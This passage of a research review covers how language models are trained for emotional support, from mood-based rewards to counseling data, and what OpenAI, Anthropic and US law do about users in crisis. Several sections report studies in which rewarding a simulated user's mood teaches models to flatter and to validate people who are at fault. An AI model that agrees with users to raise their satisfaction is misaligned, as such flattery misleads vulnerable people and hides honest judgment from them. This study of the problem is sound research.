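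1. A language model scores eight kinds of support strategy for the next turn of a conversation.
2. Other models play the supporter and the upset person and continue the conversation with different strategies. The result is a tree in which each branch is a different choice.
3. Another model scores the continuations for empathy, information, human-likeness and choice of strategy. The search passes each score back to the earlier choices, so a reply gets credit for what happens a few turns later.
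4. The researchers pair high-scoring replies with low-scoring alternatives and train the model on the pairs.

After the message about Dana, a pair might set the question "What did your manager tell you?" against the advice to apply for jobs elsewhere. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β log r₁ − β log r₂)

Here r₁ is the model's probability of writing the better reply divided by its probability before training, and r₂ is the same ratio for the worse reply. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one.

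The search started with 100 conversations and produced 423, which the researchers used to train three small models. Llama 3.1 8B's score for choosing the reference strategy rose from 29.8 to 34.5 out of 100 with the new method and to 31.3 with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also more than doubled the model's bias towards some strategies over others, while the new method slightly reduced it. Human evaluators judged the new method's replies more effective than those of ordinary fine-tuning in 58% of comparisons and less effective in 16%. These judgments are the evaluators' opinions of the replies and don't measure how the replies affect people in distress.

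The contribution of the elaborate search is less clear. When the researchers replaced the low-scoring replies with ones based on randomly chosen strategies, Qwen2.5 7B scored 22.9 instead of 23.2. The other two models' scores fell more.

People often use several strategies in one message. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, found that 17.7% of supporters' messages in ESConv did so. They rewarded a model for matching the supporter's sequence of strategies:

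reward = 1 − (edits needed) / (length of the longer sequence)

If the supporter shared a personal experience, reassured and asked a question, but the model only reassured and asked a question, the model's sequence is one edit away from the supporter's three-step sequence, and the reward is 0.67. With this reward and written reasoning before each reply, Llama 3.1 8B matched the whole sequence in 33.5% of cases, compared with 25.2% for a version limited to one strategy. GPT-5 ranked first in HEART but matched the whole sequence in only 0.7% of cases, so agreement with ESConv's online workers is a poor measure of reply quality.

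### Learning from counseling sessions

In October 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues reported in *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach* that they had trained two Chinese models, called YuanChat, on material from a Chinese provider's counseling sessions with 4,063 clients. Two language models labelled each counselor's reply by stage (exploration, comfort or action) and technique (clarification, support or challenge), and the researchers kept the 104,897 replies on which both agreed. Another model then rewrote these replies to fit their labels more closely, and YuanChat was trained on the edited versions.

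Eight clinical experts rated replies to 70 real counseling situations from 0 to 2, without knowing who or what had written them:

| Source of the reply | Empathic attunement | Choice of strategy | Helpfulness | Safety and boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huozi 3.5 before training | 0.33 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| Huozi 3.5 after training | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.26 | 1.69 |
| CharacterGLM, without this training | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
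| The original counselor | 1.13 | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.69 |

The experts rated Huozi's replies as far more attuned after training but hardly more helpful. Its recognition also barely changed. On 200 questions about what somebody in a situation thinks, feels or intends, it got 144 right before training and 146 after. The training mainly changed how the model expressed itself. The other model, GLM-4-9B, rose in helpfulness from 0.85 to 1.17, so expression and helpfulness sometimes improve together.

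The experts' ratings of the trained Huozi and of the counselors did not differ significantly, but this doesn't mean the model can replace a counselor. Most of the sessions were spoken, and a transcribed sentence may read worse than it sounded. CharacterGLM, a model built to play characters, scored highest on all four measures without this training.

In the second stage, while the model is answering, a program predicts the user's emotion and a suitable strategy, finds similar exchanges from real counseling, and adds them to the model's instructions. With three examples, counseling students' ratings of GPT-4's helpfulness rose from 0.55 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten examples worked no better than three. Some examples misled the model, for instance by bringing workplace language into a conversation about academic stress. The researchers did not measure sycophancy or changes in users.

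### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a model answer to imitate. The model tries out replies, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the reward comes from a language model that plays an upset user with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, this simulated user reasons about how the reply felt and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation ends when the user's emotional goal has been reached, after ten turns, or when the score falls to zero. The reward is the final score divided by 100:

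r = e_T / 100

The model receives a reward of 0.8 if the user ends at 80, however the conversation went. The chatbot is also instructed to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

Qwen2.5-7B's average score on a test with the same kind of simulated user rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%. The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply, and the same training method reached only 61.7 without that step. Mathematics scores hardly changed.

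Although the scale measures emotion, these scores are effectively ratings of the replies, because the users were simulated and no person's mood changed. The same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning what that model responds to. Results were worse with a more reserved and demanding simulated user, where the version that reasoned first scored 66.4.

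The trained model also used "deep empathy" about eight times as often as before. The definition of deep empathy includes disclosures that agree with the user's view. If the invented user believes that Dana sabotaged them, a reply agreeing that she did could count as empathy and improve the score.

### Whether the reward teaches over-validation

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection. In RLVER's training set, 24.6% of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-7B with this share set at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. They then gave the models 1,000 Reddit posts about conflicts, half by people whom readers had judged to be at fault. A reply counted as endorsement if it cleared the poster without naming any fault of theirs.

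The original model endorsed 34% of at-fault posters. Training without validation-seekers left that figure at 34% to 36%. Each 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training set raised it by about 3 points according to one LLM judge and 4 according to another. Rewarding a better mood therefore produces over-validation only when some users' moods improve because the model tells them they are right.

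A model might endorse more at-fault posters because it can no longer tell who is at fault, or because it has become readier to agree with everyone. Signal detection theory separates the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of blameless posters the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower c means it endorses people more readily.

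Before training, H was 61% and F was 34%, which gives a d′ of 0.69. In the runs with at least RLVER's share of validation-seekers, F rose by about 13 points on average, to 47%. If d′ had stayed the same, H would have risen to about 73%. With RLVER's own mix, H rose to between 67% and 78%. Across all the runs, going from no validation-seekers to 50% lowered c by 0.46 while d′ rose slightly, so the models could still tell the groups apart but had lowered their standard for agreeing.

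Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points even when they asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, compared with 13 points without the request. When the researchers instead told the model during training what each user wanted, it learned to endorse almost everyone who sought validation, whether or not they were at fault, and to endorse others less.

Replacing the emotion score with a general rating of the conversation reduced the effect but didn't remove it, perhaps because the rater could still see how the user reacted. Penalizing endorsement gave inconsistent results. The change did not show up in EQ-Bench 3 or ELEPHANT's validation score.

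The experiment used small models, simulated users and single replies, and Reddit's verdicts aren't always fair. But of six usable models that other teams had trained for empathy and released, five were more likely than their original models to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. The rate rose by 3 to 6 points for RLVER, depending on the judge, and from 30% to 64% for Kardia-R1. These models differ from their originals in several ways, so the comparison can't show that the reward caused the increases.

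### Warmth for some tasks only

A simpler remedy is to train a model to be warm only where warmth is useful. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, wrote training replies in different tones: direct for mathematics, firm for prompts that invite sycophancy, professional for medical questions and warm for emotional support. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B still resisted sycophancy in only 9.6% of test questions, up from 3.7%.

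The researchers also question whether warmth causes the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found. When they trained models on ordinary chatbot conversations without changing the tone, reliability often fell just as much. Llama's score on a truthfulness test dropped from 0.74 to 0.65 with or without added warmth, so training on unsuitable data can reduce reliability by itself.

This doesn't fully rule out warmth as a cause of the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues had trained models on the same conversations in a cold style and found much less harm. In Shi and colleagues' experiment with varied tones, all three models scored lower on an honesty test when every reply was warm than when the tone suited the task. Llama scored 0.27 when every reply was warm and 0.42 when the tone suited the task, both below its original 0.50.

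### Rewarding later effects

If rewarding immediate reactions favors agreement, waiting until raters see the outcome might favor advice that turns out well. In *RLHS* (2025), raters judged each piece of advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Training on these ratings produced more useful advice than training on immediate reactions, and satisfaction stayed high. The tasks involved consultancy, not emotional support.

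Research on emotional support has so far covered only later effects within the same conversation. *MICA* (2026) describes a reward that combines the progress made in one turn with gains in later turns. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a rubric that changes as the conversation develops, so it could reward listening more at the start and practical help more later. The rubric improved scores for both RLVER and MICA on three benchmarks, but its developers warn that it could also make a model more persuasive and should be monitored for manipulation and over-reliance. *PERM* (2026) combines the perspectives of the person seeking support, the supporter and a bystander. A bystander might notice flattery that the other two enjoy, although lay readers often miss endorsement.

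Other researchers want to change the goal. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimizing models for well-being, argues that immediate satisfaction is sometimes a misleading substitute for effects that appear days or weeks later, such as less regret or better relationships. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) proposes judging a system by four capacities that users keep between conversations: regulating emotions, coping, making their own decisions and staying connected to other people. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) treats dependency and coercion as risks that training should reduce.

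These goals are closer to real benefit, but they are much harder to turn into a reward. If a simulated user reports less regret a month later, that report is based on events a language model made up. Using real outcomes would mean following users for weeks and working out which of many replies had made the difference.

### What OpenAI changed

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on policy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes training the model to recognize distress, calm the conversation and refer people to professional care. The company also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and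 added reminders to take breaks in long sessions.

| Type of conversation | Replies that met the policy, earlier GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 | Undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% (over 1,000 conversations) | 39% fewer (677 replies) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% (over 1,000 conversations) | 52% fewer (630 replies) |
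| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 97% (over 1,000 conversations) | 42% fewer (507 replies) |

The two columns have different baselines, so one can't be used to check the other exactly. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, and the failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use. For real traffic, it estimates that the rate of replies that fall short of its policy dropped by 65% for mental health emergencies and for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Without the original rates, people outside the company can't tell how many failures remain.

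The clinicians agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases. If about half of the replies were undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be only 0.42 to 0.54. The direction of the change is still credible because it appeared in both the automated tests and the clinicians' ratings.

Later versions of a model can lose such gains. In the audit by Stamatis and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm more often than GPT-5 did.

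In May 2026, OpenAI added "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into another. For example, someone might say on Monday that they want to die, then ask an apparently harmless question about medication on Thursday. A separate model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks. The notes give the model information it would otherwise lack, so they address recognizing distress as well as replying to it.

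OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. Within single long conversations, the improvement was 50%. Both figures are relative and given without a starting rate, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make the model treat an ordinary question as a warning sign days later.

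### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic shapes Claude's replies with general instructions and reinforcement learning, according to *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025), a third-party summary of the company's December 2025 announcement. Separately from these replies, the Claude app shows a banner when a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Through the banner, the user can chat with a trained person, call a helpline or find local services. Anthropic gets these contacts from ThroughLine, whose network covers more than 170 countries. The app may also offer a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for coping when suicidal thoughts return.

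According to Anthropic's protocol, the banner can also appear when a user is worried about somebody else or is writing fiction about suicide. Such false alarms are hard to avoid because risky messages are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. It would find 450 of the 500 but also flag about 10,000 harmless messages, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. Warnings this unreliable are reason enough to show a small banner, but not to end the conversation.

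Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. Claude provided crisis resources when testers signaled a crisis, and it held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. This independent test supports Anthropic's account of what the product does, but the testers weren't in crisis, so it can't show whether the resources help.

### A reply that meets the policy and a user who is helped

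OpenAI's percentages measure how often a reply does what the company wants. One of its sample replies, to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, acknowledges the fear, denies that aircraft can do this, gives a breathing and grounding exercise, suggests people to contact and asks what feels most frightening. It avoids both over-validation and the omissions that DistressBench penalizes. Meeting these standards doesn't show that a terrified person would read the reply to the end, feel calmer or contact anyone.

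A company could study part of that question without a long trial. It could count how many people use the link in a banner, ask the helpline how many of them reach a counselor, and invite users to take a short survey a few days later. Low use of the link wouldn't prove failure, since some people would phone a friend instead. But unlike a compliance rate, these figures would show what users did.

### What the law requires

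California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must refer them to a crisis service. It must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires companies to refer such users to crisis services, and to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts.

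California requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, which helps with recognizing distress. Neither law requires evidence that people use the referral or are safer because of it. A company could fulfill the duty to refer by showing the same hotline number to every user who mentions suicide, even if nobody called.
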